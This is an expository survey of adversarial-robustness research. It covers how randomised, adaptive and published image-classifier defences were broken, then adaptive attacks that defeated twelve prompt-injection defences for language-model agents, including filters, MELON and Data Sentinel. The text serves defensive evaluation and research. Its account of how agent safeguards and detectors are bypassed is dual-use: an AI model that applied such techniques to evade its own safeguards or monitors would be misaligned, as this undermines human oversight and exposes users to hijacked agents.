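Some researchers doubted that averaging would defeat their own defences. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021) reports that averaging made no difference to a model that adds random noise to its input. It also notes that averaging isn't guaranteed to break every kind of randomness, which is correct, as the number line shows. The paper's main proposal, Hedge Defense, starts from a random point near the input and then adjusts the picture before classifying it. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022)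 attacked it by averaging over four draws at each step and approximating the gradients of the adjustment. Its robust accuracy was 61.0%, lower than the 63.0% for the same model without the defence.

### One attempt or many

An attacker with enough attempts may not need to average over the defence's random draws, which takes some skill. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly and succeeds if the model misclassifies it once. They call this the Nag Factor, after children who nag their parents until they give in.

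If a randomised model labels a picture correctly with probability p and makes a fresh draw each time, it labels all N submissions of it correctly with probability p^N. When p is 0.99, that probability is about 0.90 for 10 submissions and 0.37 for 100. The attacker needs no access to the model and doesn't have to improve the picture.

Lucas and colleagues compare this with a model that draws its random numbers once and reuses them for every input. If 1,000 attacked pictures each have p = 0.99, both versions get about 990 right the first time. After each picture has been submitted 100 times, the version with fixed numbers still gets about 990 right, while the version that redraws them has made at least one mistake on more than 600.

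They tested this with randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes a majority vote of the labels. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test picture to calculate how often votes of different sizes would give the wrong label. Fixed noise was more robust than fresh noise against repeated submissions at every vote size, including the 100 copies that the method's designers used.

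The comparison assumes that the attacker keeps sending the same input. Varying the attack changes the result, as the earlier example of a chatbot with a fiction filter and a cipher filter shows. Suppose the developer picks a filter by a secret coin toss, either once or afresh for each message. The attacker's chance of getting through at least once is:

| | One attempt | Same attack twice | Each attack once | Same attack ten times |
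|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One toss, then keep the filter** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **New toss for each message** | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.999 |

Keeping the filter works better against an attacker who only repeats one attack, but worse against one who tries both. Neither plan helps much against an attacker who has many attempts and varies them. A developer could make the draw depend on the input and a secret key, so that identical inputs always got the same treatment, but the attacker could then get a new draw by changing one pixel.

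The results of Meunier and colleagues are therefore compatible with those of Lucas and colleagues. In the first game, the attacker has one attempt and the score is the average error. In the second, the attacker has many attempts and needs to succeed only once. The second game is closer to the situation of a chatbot user who wants dangerous instructions, because one complete answer is enough. A developer who reports a 1% attack success rate per attempt should also say how many attempts an attacker can make.

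Lucas and colleagues also tested whether randomness helps against a single attack by someone who can see the model. They used a standard gradient attack on fresh-noise and fixed-noise versions of three defences. For smoothing, the two versions were about equally robust once the vote included five or more copies. The second defence adds noise to a picture and then adjusts it to look more like the training data. Its two versions behaved almost identically.

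The third defence, DiffPure, adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, the kind of network that many image generators use. Its robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with a single fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised it to 83%, and using three matched the result with fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising step. The experiment doesn't show whether the 21-point gap between fresh and fixed noise is a real benefit of hiding the noise from the attacker or whether the changing noise interfered with the attack used in the test.

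Fixed numbers also make a defence easier to test. Lucas and colleagues took slices of one to six dimensions through the space around a picture and checked a grid of points in each slice for mistakes. On an undefended model, the grid found 98% of the vulnerable pictures and one run of a gradient attack found 92%. On k-Winners-Take-All, a published defence, the grid found 95% and the gradient attack found 63%. The defence had made adversarial examples harder to find without removing most of them, which a developer relying on the gradient attack could have missed.

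Randomness hinders attackers who can't see the model and have to learn from its replies, because it makes those replies noisy. Smoothing also needs fresh noise, because its mathematical guarantee no longer holds if the attacker knows the noise in advance. Lucas and colleagues still advise designers to avoid randomness where they can, and otherwise to test a fixed version alongside the random one.

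### Adapting the model to the attack

A defender who knows the attack can do far more than randomise. In *Machine vs Machine*, Hamm and Mehra (2017) used the one-step gradient method to attack a network that classifies handwritten digits, raising its error rate from 2.6% to 98.3%. Retraining the network on the attacked images reduced its error on them to 1.5%. The defender's advantage disappeared when Hamm and Mehra computed new attacks against the retrained network.

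In that experiment the defender had the correct labels of the attacked pictures, but a deployed model has only the pictures. A transductive defence updates the model on the batch of inputs it is about to label, then labels that batch. Other defences leave the model unchanged and purify the input, which means altering it to remove whatever the attacker added.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning*, set out a threat model for the transductive case. The attacker alters a batch of inputs and gives it to the defender without labels. The defender trains a new model, and a referee counts its errors on that batch only. This is a maximin game, because the attacker maximises the error before the defender minimises it. By the minimax inequality, its value is never worse for the defender than that of the usual game, in which the attacker responds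 to a fixed model.

If the defender's models are flexible enough, the value of the game is zero error, because some model labels any given batch perfectly. But the defender would need the correct labels to pick out that model, and those labels are what it is trying to find. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the value of the game doesn't show whether a usable defence exists.

The apparent advantage of adapting after the input arrives is also easy to lose. If a defence handles one picture at a time and uses no random numbers, its adaptation and prediction steps together form a single fixed classifier, though a slow one. An attacker who knows the procedure can then choose a picture with the classifier already fixed, as in the usual game.

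Chen and colleagues prove that adapting can help in one artificial problem, in which the data form two overlapping clouds of points and training examples are scarce. Under attack, any model trained in advance does little better than guessing, while their adaptive defender is almost always right. It builds one classifier that labels the new point plus and another that labels it minus, then keeps whichever makes fewer errors on training examples it has set aside.

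However, the last step of the proof assumes that the attacked point is independent of those reserved examples, even though the threat model lets the attacker see them. If the attacker could tailor the point to them, the defence would again amount to a single classifier fixed in advance, and the first half of the theorem shows that such a classifier must fail. The result therefore seems to depend on keeping the reserved examples secret.

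### Attacking every model the rule might produce

Transductive defences are harder to attack than fixed models because the defender updates the model on the attacker's pictures. Every change to the pictures therefore changes the model, and the attacker can't easily calculate how. A simple approach is to attack the current model, run the defender's update on the result, attack the updated model, and repeat. This often fails because each batch of pictures fools the model it was made against but may not fool the one the defender then trains on it.

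Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021) found a better method in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*. The attacker still simulates the defence round by round but keeps every model it produces. In each round, the attacker looks for input changes that fool all the models so far. At the end, the attacker picks the batch of changed inputs that did best against the model trained on that batch. This resembles expectation over transformation, but with a set of possible models instead of a set of possible random draws.

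The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. For the first column of results, the researchers ran AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks for fixed models, on a fixed model and then passed the altered pictures to the defence. The last column is for the underlying model without the defence.

| Defence | AutoAttack | Strongest attack tried | Underlying model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime masking and cleansing, ordinary model | 94.2% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
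| Runtime masking and cleansing, model trained on attacks | 77.9% | 39.6% | 44.3% |
| DENT, best of seven models | 64.4% | 59.3% | 58.0% |
| Domain-adversarial network | 66.6% | 5.5% | 0.0% |

Runtime masking and cleansing retrains the model on stored examples that resemble the input. It made an already fairly robust model easier to attack. DENT adjusts a small part of the network to make its predictions more confident. Its designers had reported gains of more than 20 points, but across the seven models that Chen and colleagues tested, the change ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 2.4. These tests processed batches in their natural order, which favours the defender. An attacker who could collect inputs and choose what order to send them in broke DENT completely.

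Chen and colleagues also tested URejectron, which declines to label inputs that differ too much from its training data. It has a mathematical guarantee for sufficiently simple kinds of model. When they used it with a deep network that reads traffic signs, it accepted some barely altered pictures that the network then misread, and it rejected harmless pictures that were slightly brighter than usual.

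### Nine defences tested again

Croce and colleagues re-tested nine defences that purify the input or adapt the model. Their attacker knew the whole procedure but not the state of the random number generator. They found that every original paper had overestimated robustness. Four of the defences made the underlying model weaker. The table shows six of the nine.

| Defence | Reported | Re-tested | Underlying model alone | Running time |
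|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge Defense | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversary layer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| AID-Purifier | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Reversal with natural supervision | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Self-supervised purification | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Score-based purification | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

The anti-adversary layer alters an image to make the model more confident in its initial prediction. This almost never changes the prediction, so it can rarely correct a mistake, but it flattens the gradients that many attacks follow. Croce and colleagues ran an attack that uses only the final label, with 10,000 queries, and got the same result with and without the layer.

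Other papers had tested their defences mainly by attacking the underlying model and reusing the altered pictures, which leaves out any attacker who responds to the defence. This test can also overstate robustness, because AutoAttack by default returns the original picture when an attack fails. If the underlying model is already robust, many of the supposedly attacked pictures are unaltered. For the defence that uses natural supervision, this procedure gave a robust accuracy of 67.0%. The figure fell to 63.9% when the attack always returned an altered picture, and to 58.4% when Croce and colleagues attacked the full defence.

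Score-based purification is a partial exception. It raised the robust accuracy of an undefended model from zero to about a third, though models trained on attacks are much more robust and run far faster. Croce and colleagues still think the general approach is promising. Researchers were still investigating whether it can work in 2026, when Bianchettin, Rossolini and Buttazzo studied making a non-robust pretrained model robust by training it on attacks after deployment, using a small set of unlabelled inputs.

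A model that learns from its inputs can also be attacked in a new way. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* describes an attack that adds a few malicious inputs to a batch. The model adapts to them and then mislabels other people's unaltered inputs. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, caution that researchers may overstate this danger if they assume too powerful an attacker. But the attack would be impossible against a fixed model that labels each input separately.

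### What an attacker can't rehearse

An attacker who knows the rule a defence uses to react to inputs can simulate the reaction before sending anything. The defender therefore moves first by adopting the rule, even if the defender's computer applies it after the input arrives. The attacker can't predict random numbers that the defender hasn't drawn yet, or use information that only the defender has.

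Chen and colleagues found one defence in which fresh randomness helped substantially. After receiving a batch of inputs, the defender uses new random numbers to train a model from scratch on simulated attacks. The attacker trained ten such models and looked for input changes that fooled all of them, but many of these changes failed on the defender's new model. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 54.1% against the strongest attack, compared with 45.3% for a single model trained in the same way beforehand. An attacker who trained more than ten models might narrow the gap.

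Hiding information from the attacker doesn't guarantee a similar gain. Runtime masking and cleansing carries its updated model from one input to the next. Chen and colleagues hid the defender's copy from their attacker, but the attacker ran the same procedure with different random numbers and produced models similar enough to the defender's for the attack to work.

Retraining for every batch also takes too much compute for most services. The 54.1% figure is for one submission, but an attacker who can resubmit the same batch faces a new model each time. If the outcome for a picture varies between retrainings, the attacker's chance of at least one success grows with every attempt.

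## How published image-classifier defences were broken

Most defences for image classifiers neither randomise nor adapt. Their designers train a model, test it against some attacks and publish the results. Other researchers can then study the model for as long as they like, and since 2016 they have broken many published defences, often with small changes to attacks the designers had already tried.

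### Defensive distillation

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed training two networks of the same design, one after the other. The first learns from pictures with ordinary labels. The second learns from the probabilities the first one assigns, such as a 60% chance that a badly written digit is a 7 and a 40% chance that it is a 1. The researchers hoped that these softer labels would make the second network less sensitive to small changes in a picture.

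Papernot and colleagues' attack succeeded 95.89% of the time against an ordinary network that reads handwritten digits, and 0.45% of the time against a distilled one. On CIFAR-10, distillation cut the success rate from 87.89% to 5.11%. It also shrank the gradients by factors of up to 10^30, which they took as evidence that the network had become less sensitive to changes in its input.

In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner made a few small changes to the same attack and succeeded on 96.4% of digits, as they reported in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. That month, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped the one-step gradient method. In August, Carlini and Wagner published *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, with a stronger attack that succeeded every time on both collections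 of pictures. In 2017, the designers conceded in *Extending Defensive Distillation* that attackers could now evade the original defence, and proposed a variant.

### How the distillation break worked

A classifier gives each label a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. With z for the scores and T for a setting called the temperature, label i gets the probability:

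**p_i = e^(z_i / T) / (sum over all labels j of e^(z_j / T))**

To make a distilled network, Papernot and colleagues trained it at a high temperature, such as 100, and then used it at a temperature of 1. Training at a temperature of 100 divides the scores by 100, which would make the labels look almost equally likely, so the network learns to produce scores about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner added up the sizes of the scores for each picture and found an average total of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

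Suppose there are only two labels, and an ordinary network gives "7" a score of 5 and "1" a score of 0. The probability of a 7 is about 0.993. If the score for a 7 changes slightly, the probability changes by about 0.0066 times as much, which is a small slope but enough for an attacker to follow. In a distilled network the scores might be 500 and 0. The probability of a 1 is then about 10^−217, which is too small for 32-bit arithmetic, so the computer rounds both the probability and the slope to zero. An attacker who calculates how each pixel affects the probabilities gets zero for every pixel and can't tell how to change the image.

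However, multiplying both scores by 100 doesn't change which is larger, so the network labels every picture as it did before, and the adversarial examples remain. The attacker can find them by dividing the scores by 100 before applying softmax, which restores the slope of 0.0066, and using that slope to alter a picture. The attacker then gives the altered picture to the real network.

Carlini and Wagner's August attack avoids the probabilities altogether. To make the network choose a target label t, the attacker looks for the change to the picture that minimises:

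**(size of the change)² + c × max(largest other score − score of t, −κ)**

The second part of the loss falls as the target class's score approaches the highest score among the other classes. It uses the raw scores, so rounding can't reduce the gradient to zero. The constant c sets the balance between fooling the network and keeping the change to the image small, and κ sets how far the target's score should exceed the next highest.

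Distillation forced the new attack to make somewhat larger changes but never stopped it. The average change needed, measured as a Euclidean distance, rose from 1.76 for ordinary networks to 2.2 for distilled ones on handwritten digits, and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. When Carlini and Wagner varied the distillation temperature, the older attack's success rate on digits fell from 91% at a temperature of 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100, but the temperature had no visible effect on how large a change the new attack needed.

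Carlini and Wagner confirmed this by making adversarial examples on an ordinary network and using them to fool a distilled one, which requires no gradients from the distilled network. Dividing the scores by the temperature did not make the one-step gradient method work, and they said they could not explain why.

### Detectors, combinations and the 2018 conference papers

Some researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of labelling them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject. Six were much less effective than reported, even against an attacker who didn't know there was a detector, because their designers had tested them against weak attacks. One detector examined the classifier's inner layers and caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a better attack, it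 caught 81% while rejecting 28% of ordinary pictures.

Carlini and Wagner then attacked each of the ten detectors with full knowledge of how it worked. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple image datasets. For several detectors, they treated "adversarial" as an extra label that scored higher than the others whenever the detector flagged an image. They could then attack the classifier and detector together as one network.

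One detector failed because it relied on a statistical difference between normal and adversarial images that was specific to a dataset of handwritten digits. The digits sit in the middle of the picture, so the border pixels are nearly always zero, and standard attacks happened to change them slightly. An attacker could evade the detector by leaving the border unchanged. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no blank border.

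In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) attacked several combinations of such defences, including a group of detectors, and found them not much harder to beat than their individual parts.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were said to withstand attackers with full access to the model but came without proof. Seven relied on what the paper called obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design deprived attackers of useful gradients. Some used operations such as rounding, which have no useful slope. Others used random numbers, or such a long chain of calculations that the gradients shrank to nothing or grew out of control. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

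Thermometer encoding, one of the six defences, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Most small changes to the value leave the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. The attackers kept the real encoding when calculating the model's output, but replaced it with a smooth ramp of roughly the same shape when calculating gradients. This method, called backward pass differentiable approximation, gives gradients that are slightly wrong but good enough over many steps. The designers had reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they also trained the model on attacks. The new attack reduced that to 30%, below the roughly 50% for a model trained on attacks without the encoding.

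### Thirteen defences whose designers had tried to break them

Designers responded by testing more carefully. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences whose designers tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues chose twelve image defences and one speech-recognition defence from three leading conferences, and weakened or defeated all thirteen using only known techniques.

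The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for five of the thirteen, with changes of up to about 8/255.

| Defence | Reported | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, trained on attacks | 50% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% |
| ME-Net, trained on attacks | About 50% | 32% |
| Mixup inference | About 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative version | 55% | 37% |

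The mistakes were often ordinary. The code for the error-correcting defence took an exponential and then a logarithm. These should cancel out, but on a computer they lose precision and spoil the gradients. Another defence, a group of networks trained to disagree, had a reported accuracy of 48% under a smaller limit of 0.01, but its designers had run their attack for only ten steps. Larger steps cut the accuracy to 26%, and running for 250 steps cut it to 10%. Repeating the attack from different starting points and then adding a second kind of attack reduced it to zero.

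Asymmetrical adversarial training uses a separate detector for each label. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand attack because its designers "seemed to have done everything right". But the designers had tested it with an attack that had a flawed objective. The attack tried to raise the score of any wrong detector, when it only needed to fool the detector for the label the classifier had chosen. A corrected attack on another version of the defence cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

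Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defences. One group didn't reply, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked.

### AI-Guardian, Sabre and other recent cases

AI-Guardian appeared in 2023 at IEEE S&P, a top computer-security conference. It covers part of each picture with a secret pattern and shuffles the labels in a secret order. In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) recovered all the secrets by sending the model pictures and studying its outputs, with GPT-4 writing the attack code. He found the covered pixels by changing one pixel at a time and noting which changes had no effect. The attack cut robust accuracy on handwritten digits from a reported 98% to 8%. The secrets couldn't serve as a key in Kerckhoffs's sense, because attackers could work them out by using the system.

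Sabre, a defence accepted for a 2024 conference, filters images before classifying them. Its designers reported that the best attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded only 11% of the time. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) found that Sabre's test code replaced the filter's usable gradients with a poor approximation. When he removed the replacement, robust accuracy fell to zero.

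Sabre's designers then revised the defence three times, and Carlini broke each version. The first revision rounded the pixel values, and their attempt to smooth the rounding produced gradients that pointed away from the adversarial examples. On 24 and 27 May 2024 they released further changes, including another rounding step, and Carlini reduced that version's accuracy to zero on 27 May. They released a fourth version on 4 June. Attacking it in the standard way raised its accuracy to 100%, so Carlini reversed the direction of each step and the accuracy fell to 4%, less than random guessing among ten labels would achieve.

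Sabre's designers said they had understood an adaptive attack to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each picture. They considered attacks designed specifically against Sabre outside the scope of their paper. But readers would expect a published defence to face attackers who had read the paper, and Carlini notes that the designers never limited their claim in it to the attacks they had tested.

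Also in 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which combines a network's predictions for noisy copies of an image at several resolutions. Later that year, a group including Carlini and Tramèr found that the defence's randomness and its method of combining predictions hid the gradients, and their attack removed most of the reported robustness.

### Warning signs

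The original papers for several of these defences reported results that should have raised doubts. Most of these results showed what Gilmer and colleagues call hardness inversion, in which a stronger attack does worse than a weaker one, probably because of a flaw that a better-designed attack would avoid.

| Warning sign | Example |
|---|---|
| An attack that can't see the model does better than one that can | Thermometer encoding scored 67% against the first and 80% against the second |
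| One large step works better than many small ones | Sabre scored higher against 100 steps than against one |
| Permitting larger changes makes the attack less successful | One attack on AI-Guardian fell from 20% success to under 10% |
| The attack fails even when it can change everything | Sabre scored about 93% when any picture could become solid grey |
| The model is more accurate under attack | A Sabre model for speech commands scored 84% without an attack and 96% with one |

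Athalye and colleagues add that random guessing shouldn't find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Sabre's designers explained the last row of the table by saying that their filter also removes noise from ordinary recordings, and filters more strongly when there is more noise. This might explain some improvement, but an attacker with full access could leave the recording unchanged, so accuracy under the best attack can't be higher than accuracy without an attack.

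The Odds are Odd reported a detector that caught 71% of attacks. The detector looked for pictures whose labels changed when it added noise. Tramèr and colleagues found no clear warning signs in the paper, but they evaded the detector every time by making pictures whose scores resembled those of ordinary pictures from another class and stayed stable under noise.

### Why adversarial training lasted

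In 2017, Aleksander Madry and colleagues wrote adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks against itself, as a min-max problem. With θ for the network's weights, x for a picture, y for its correct label, δ for the attacker's change and L for the network's error, the designer looks for:

**min over θ of (average over training pictures of (max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)))**

Each number in δ must lie between −ε and ε. The inner maximum is the attacker's best response to the current network, and the outer minimum is the defender's choice in anticipation of that response. The defender moves first on this side of the minimax inequality, so training targets the problem that arises after the model is published.

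Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Madry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. The method starts from a random point within ε of the original picture and repeatedly takes a small step that increases the network's error, moving the picture back within ε if it goes too far. It then adjusts the network to label the resulting picture correctly, and repeats the process throughout training. Unlike in the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues, the attacker takes several steps against the current network before each update.

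Athalye and colleagues attacked nine defences from ICLR 2018, including Madry and colleagues' adversarial training, whose claims they could not refute. Adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, and they found no sign that it relied on obfuscated gradients. Madry and colleagues had also checked for signs of this themselves. The only other defence that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients was a variant of adversarial training, and its claims also survived.

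Part of the reason is that these papers claimed less. A model with 47% robust accuracy still mislabels more than half of the attacked pictures, and the accuracy claimed for the variant was only 16%, under a limit half as large. The protection also depends on the kind of attack used in training. A model trained against small changes to every pixel has only limited protection against attacks that measure the size of a change differently, for example by the number of pixels altered.

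Adversarial training can also lose its benefits when the training attack is weak. The thermometer encoding model was trained on attacks that followed poor gradients, so it learned to resist only those. ME-Net, which randomly removes pixels and reconstructs the picture, had the same problem. It reached 32% robust accuracy, while the same kind of network reaches 40% or more with adversarial training alone. Adding a step that hides gradients may therefore make an adversarially trained model less robust.

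Researchers now usually test adversarially trained models with AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020. It runs four different attacks and sets their step sizes automatically, which prevents mistakes like stopping after ten steps. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to rank classifiers. The main CIFAR-10 ranking gives the attacker full access to the model and allows changes of up to 8/255. The ranking generally excludes models that randomise, run an optimisation for each input or lack usable gradients, because AutoAttack can overestimate their robustness. In 2024 the best models scored a little over 70%, a large improvement since 2018, but more than a quarter of pictures were still open to changes that people can barely see.

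AutoAttack can't replace an attack designed for a particular defence. Sabre's designers used it and still reported high robustness. Carlini points out that AutoAttack's creators had described it as a complement to adaptive attacks.

### What the record shows

The number of broken defences doesn't by itself show that nearly all defences fail, because researchers choose which ones to attack. Carlini says he chose AI-Guardian from the hundreds of defences published each year because a top conference had accepted it and it was "obviously insecure". Its failure shows that expert reviewers can miss serious mistakes, but it is weak evidence of how common such mistakes are. Researchers may also give up on defences they can't break and never publish the attempt. Carlini is an author of nearly all the attacks described here, so the record partly reflects what one small group found interesting.

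This objection applies less to the larger studies. Carlini and Wagner took the first seven papers on detection, regardless of quality. Athalye and colleagues included every defence at one conference that met their criteria, and seven of the nine failed at least partly. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, but they reported the result for every defence they initially selected. Similar failures have occurred in other areas, and Nasr and colleagues list examples that include defences against poisoned training data and methods for making models forget information.

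Peer review may make the problem worse. Carlini suspects that reviewers find near-perfect robustness more tempting than a marginal gain. They may well accept a weak defence that looks excellent because its test was faulty, and reject a better one that shows only a modest improvement under a sound test. Published defences could then be less robust, relative to their claims, than unpublished ones.

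The record is strong evidence that designers' own tests are unreliable, even when they include adaptive attacks. Passing a test means little if weak defences often pass it too. As a hypothetical example, suppose that one new defence in ten is as robust as its designers say. If all of these pass their designers' tests, but half of the rest do too, a defence that passes has only about an 18% chance of being as robust as claimed.

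Designers choose both the defence and the attack that tests it, which helps explain why their tests miss so much. If they keep adjusting the defence until their attack fails, the defence has moved last, but the real attacker will move after publication. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to the test data that researchers hold back until a model is trained. If the designers change the defence after seeing the result, they need a new attack. An outside team can help because its members have a reason to keep looking after the first few attacks fail.

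These attacks don't show that robust image classifiers are impossible. An attack refutes a claim about one defence under one threat model, and several of the thirteen defences kept some of their robustness. Tramèr and colleagues say that the underlying techniques may have merit. For example, they couldn't reduce the accuracy of ME-Net's classifier below 10%, even though its designers had trained that version only on pictures with missing pixels, not on attacks. Adversarial training has held up for years, and some other defences come with mathematical proofs of robustness.

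## Language model defences tested by attackers who adapt

Researchers who defend language models often rely on static tests, as the early designers of image defences did. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the designers had reported near-zero attack success rates, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The team included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

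### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Three of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks where text came from, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted text, and RPO adds wording that its designers optimised against simulated attacks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters, separate classifiers that screen text for signs of an attack.

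The last two defences depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel shows a model the untrusted text and asks it to repeat a secret word. If the model fails, Data Sentinel treats the text as an attack. MELON runs an agent twice, replacing the user's request the second time with a request for a summary. If the agent takes the same actions in both runs, the text it read is probably causing them.

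Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack. In each, the attacker proposes attempts, scores them, keeps the best and revises those. Gradient methods calculate which words to swap, much as image attackers calculate which pixels to change. The team considers these methods unreliable for text and used them only on RPO. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model learns from its own successes and failures. It could read the methods section of each defence's paper, and made five attempts in each of 32 sessions per test case. In the search attack, one language model rewrites earlier attempts and another scores them from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries. In the fourth family, people write the attacks.

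The attacker's access ranged from full knowledge of the model to seeing only its replies. Against filters, the search attack also received the filter's confidence score. The team assumed throughout that the attacker had plenty of computing power. For each defence, they chose the attack that seemed most likely to work and mostly kept the original paper's test, so the results are not a ranking of the defences.

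### Static and adaptive results

Many of the tests used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent handles emails, messages and bookings while an attacker hides instructions in what the agent reads. The table compares AgentDojo's fixed attack template with the search attack. Every row uses Gemini 2.5 Pro except the last, because MetaSecAlign is itself a model.

| Defence | Static attack | Search attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
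|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 73% |

MetaSecAlign's designers had reported that static attacks succeeded 2% of the time. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, it got the model to do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

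PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but the agent using it completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep even their limited robustness if someone tuned them to block harmless text less often.

A low static rate may also have nothing to do with the defence. GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed template every time with no defence, yet the search attack succeeded against it 75% of the time. Anyone who tested a new defence on that model with that template would have measured 0% even if the defence did nothing. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in *AutoDojo* with Claude Haiku 4.5, against which the template succeeded only 0.3% of the time without a defence.

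### What secrecy was worth

Tests of MELON provide a rare measurement of how much a defence gains when attackers don't know about it. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew its paper and code. Most of MELON's protection therefore came from secrecy, and even with secrecy it stopped only 24% of attacks.

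This result covers one defence on one model, and the ignorant attacker could still query the defended system hundreds of times. Queries can reveal a lot about a defence. For example, the attacking model that Ma and colleagues built starts each round by guessing the type of defence from the attempts so far. A developer who relies on secrecy would also need to limit how often outsiders can test the system, and can't make the design secret again once somebody publishes it.

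Secrecy may help more against people who make only a few attempts. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest without telling the contestants that defences might be present. With the MELON defence, the share of successful submissions against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. Against GPT-5 with a low reasoning setting, the share rose from 1.9% to 2.4%, so MELON showed no benefit there.

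### People against automated search

More than 500 people entered the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes. They wrote text to hide in AgentDojo's data, watched how the agent reasoned and acted, and tried again. Shorter attacks scored more points, which encouraged contestants to keep looking for new ideas after their first success.

Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search attack on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded in every case, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours people, because many of them attempted each case independently and the search attack had only one run. Three contestants attempted all 29 cases. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search attack beat the other two.

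An automated search was therefore about as good as a strong individual attacker and worse than a crowd. The developer of a public chatbot should probably worry more about the crowd, because attackers can share what works.

### Why text is harder to test than images

A word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can, so gradients are only a rough guide to which replacement will help. GCG, a widely used gradient attack, takes 500 steps of 512 trials each, or 256,000 trials in total, to find a string of just 20 tokens (words or parts of words).

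Tests on images also limit how far the attacker can change a picture. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that researchers almost always let attackers of language models write anything. Nobody can search all possible text thoroughly, and many successful attacks use tactics such as social engineering, which are hard to express as a quantity for a computer to optimise. Algorithms were better than people at fooling image classifiers, but people still find the worst inputs for language models more reliably than algorithms do.

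It can also be hard to tell whether an attack has worked. Anyone can count mislabelled pictures, but a person without expertise may not know whether a chatbot's instructions for a bomb are usable. Researchers often ask another language model to judge, but that model can make mistakes or be fooled by the same attack. The reinforcement-learning attacker that Nasr and colleagues trained sometimes raised its score without achieving the attack's goal, so they checked the apparently successful attacks by hand. Attacks on agents are easier to assess because a program can check, for example, whether the agent sent the email the attacker wanted.

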